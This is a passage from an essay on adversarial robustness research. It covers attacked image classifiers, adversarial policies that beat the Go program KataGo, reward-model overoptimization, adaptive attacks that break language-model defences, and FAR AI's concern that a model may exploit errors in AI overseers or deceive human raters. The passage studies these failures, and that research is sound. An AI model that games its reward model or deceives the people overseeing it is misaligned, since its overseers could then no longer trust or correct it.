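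Adversarial training has gained nearly 30 points since 2017, but the best model still fails on about a quarter of attacked images in a collection with only ten categories. It is also less accurate on ordinary images than the best unprotected model, whose accuracy Bunzel gives as 99.50%. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is larger for harder collections. Thirty protected ImageNet models average 73.1% on ordinary photographs and 46.7% on attacked ones with a limit of 4 steps, while the best unprotected model reaches 91% on ordinary photographs.

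Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger models and more data would close the gap. They trained many networks of different sizes and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants, including α, which earlier meant a step size. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. It also predicts that even reaching the estimate for humans would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

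The estimate of 90.46% for human accuracy is rough. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images on which their best model failed, and got about 64% of them right. The estimate assumes that they would have labelled all the other images correctly. Nobody had designed the changes to fool people, so the estimate also does not measure human worst-case performance.

But the study also revealed a fault in the test. Using answers from the three people and GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. Some now looked like a different animal. Without these images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from using a norm to define "the same picture", but most of the gap between the model and people remains.

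### Programs that play Go better than any person

In February 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues attacked video-game agents by altering the agents' visual input. The attacker in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it had learned by playing against itself, an opponent that could punish many of its mistakes. They trained an attacking network from scratch, using only games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking network could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights.

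The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. One could dismiss this as a quirk of the rules, so Wang and colleagues changed KataGo to pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. They then trained a new attacker, which learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones. KataGo did not detect the threat to the ring until the attacker was about to capture it.

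| Attacker | KataGo's defence | KataGo's search per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | None | 99.9% |
| Second | No early passing | None | 100% |
| Second | No early passing | 4,096 steps | 95.7% |
| Second | None | 10 million steps | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs can beat both attackers, which shows that the attackers won by exploiting specific errors in KataGo, not by playing Go better overall. Training the attackers took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the first one took 0.13%. The ring strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

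Wang and colleagues found that the flaw persisted in versions of KataGo adversarially trained to resist their attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: training on positions built by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

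These results weaken an assumption in MIRI's 2014 agenda that researchers could leave flaws in perception for a capable system to fix. On average, KataGo played far better than any person, but it still made an error that amateurs could exploit. The comparison is imperfect because KataGo's weights were fixed, so it could not learn from its defeats. In 2024, repeated retraining gave a program roughly that opportunity, but new attackers still beat it.

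The Go experiments do not show an agent exploiting errors in its own goal. Another player had to find the flaw.

### Learned rewards under heavy optimisation

Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that an agent's own search for reward could find such errors without an attacker. In October 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested a version of this claim on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

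Companies commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then optimise a language model to score highly on it. Collecting human ratings for every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict its scores, optimised a language model against a small one, and scored the answers with the large one. The scores from the small model kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

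One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. They found that the large model's score approximately followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity d measures how strongly the selection favours unusual answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, choosing the best of 10 answers gives R = 0.83, the best of 100 gives 1.00, and the best of 10,000 gives only 0.81. Enlarging the small model, or training it on more data, delayed the decline.

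This is worse than the simple case where errors are independent of true value, because in that case more search still brings better results. It is closer to Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that pours bleach down the drain.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about adversarial examples. The judge was a network, so the results show one model diverging from another rather than from human judgment. The high-scoring answers were also not slight alterations of good ones, and the small models may just have been inaccurate on unfamiliar text. The 2016 argument applies in either case, because it requires only that a search for high scores finds errors that an average over typical answers would miss, which happened here.

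### Defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues retested twelve recent defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Carlini had helped expose the same pattern in 2018.

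Larger models are harder to break but remain vulnerable. *Risk Under Pressure*, a 2026 study of how much computation attacks require, reports that breaking larger models took 2.8 times as much computation with one kind of attack and 20 times as much with another, but that the attacks eventually succeeded about as often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models capable of assisting biochemical misuse are in circulation and that people can consistently circumvent their safeguards.

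Results on narrower tasks are more encouraging. In a case study on spam, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training a language-model classifier needs before attacks succeed at most 10% of the time. The number of training examples needed fell as N^(−0.42), where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needed about 60% fewer. However, each round of training took more compute for larger models, and models of every size missed the target when trained against a weaker attack than the one used in the test.

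Using more computation when a model is run can also help. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), it made models that take both images and text more resistant to attack, even without adversarial training, as long as the attacked images stayed close to the training data. When the attacker could change the images more, models with little or no adversarial training gained much less.

### Three judgements of what the research was for

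As attacks accumulated, researchers disagreed about whether small perturbations deserved so much attention. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most defence papers studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Goodfellow, who had helped start this research, co-wrote the paper.

Gilmer and colleagues asked what a real attacker can do. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, has to get past software that recognises the video. Viewers do not mind if the picture is cropped or filmed off a television, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change invisible. Other attackers can submit any input that does not look suspicious, or any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues found few cases in which an attacker has to start from a given image and make only an undetectable change. They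 exempted work on spam and malware from this criticism, because the limits on attackers there came from real conditions.

The best objection is that attackers with more freedom can also make the tiny changes. A model that fails on them is not secure against the streamer either, so a small-perturbation test can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Gilmer and colleagues also limited their criticism to papers motivated by security. They linked adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. That link supports the argument about learned rewards, since an agent seeking reward has no reason to restrict itself to small changes.

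In September 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published a safety agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It made robustness one of four main areas, with adversarial robustness as a distinct topic within it, and called for work on attacks that people can see and that developers have not anticipated. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

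*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the non-profit FAR AI, contains the main objection to prioritizing adversarial robustness. The objection is that machine-learning researchers had already worked on the problem for years and made only modest progress, so a few more safety researchers might achieve little. FAR AI preferred to look for safety methods that work even when models have exploitable errors.

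Its essay, which shares authors with the Go paper, is mainly about plans in which one model helps to train or check another. The helper might be a reward model, an automated critic or a tool for inspecting the main model. If the helper has exploitable errors, the main model may learn to exploit them. FAR AI rated this risk by the main model's ability and incentive to do so:

| Role of the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
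|---|---|---|
| Learned reward in reinforcement learning | High | High |
| Automated help with supervising difficult tasks | High | High |
| Source of behaviour to imitate | Low | Low to medium |
| Tool for testing or inspecting the finished model | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective. So are FAR AI's probabilities for when researchers will solve adversarial robustness: 20% before AI transforms society, 45% afterwards and 35% never. FAR AI worried less about exploitable errors in the main model, because a model with good goals might fix them.

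One objection is that training may not find a weakness that a determined attacker finds. Wang and colleagues' attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo until they won, whereas developers can limit how far a model is optimised against its reward, or update the reward with new human ratings during training. FAR AI granted that human feedback helps, but warned that the main model may find errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to deceive those people too. Gao and colleagues' results support both sides, since moderate optimisation improved the answers but further optimisation eventually exploited the reward model.

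FAR AI had worried about the use of AI to oversee AI. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, leading developers increasingly do this, including in safety evaluations. One of the ten principles in the accompanying report on AI agents is resilience against adversaries. Russell and Tegmark, who had left adversarial examples out of their 2015 article, were on the steering committee.

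### What people had grounds to expect in 2016

The table compares the later findings with the evidence available at the end of 2016.

| Later finding | Grounds for expecting it in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Most new defences fail against adapted attacks | Strong. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder and defensive distillation had both failed this way. |
| Training against a stronger attack helps, but only partly | Fair. Longer attacks had already defeated single-step training on ImageNet. |
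| The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on a quarter of attacked images in 2026 | Weak. Nobody had yet reported a serious attempt with large networks and long searches. |
| Agents share the classifiers' weakness | Fair. They used similar networks, and the Future of Life Institute's survey had raised the question. |
| Optimising a learned reward eventually makes results worse | Fair. Amodei and colleagues had published the argument, but no experiment. |
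| A superhuman Go program loses to a strategy that amateurs can beat | None. |

Mądry and colleagues were specialists with better results than anyone had in 2016, and they thought secure networks might be close. It would therefore be hindsight to call an agenda writer careless for hoping for a solution a year earlier.

The Go result went against what theory suggested. In idealised form, self-play training provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so a reader in 2016 had more reason to expect Go programs to be free of such errors than to have them.
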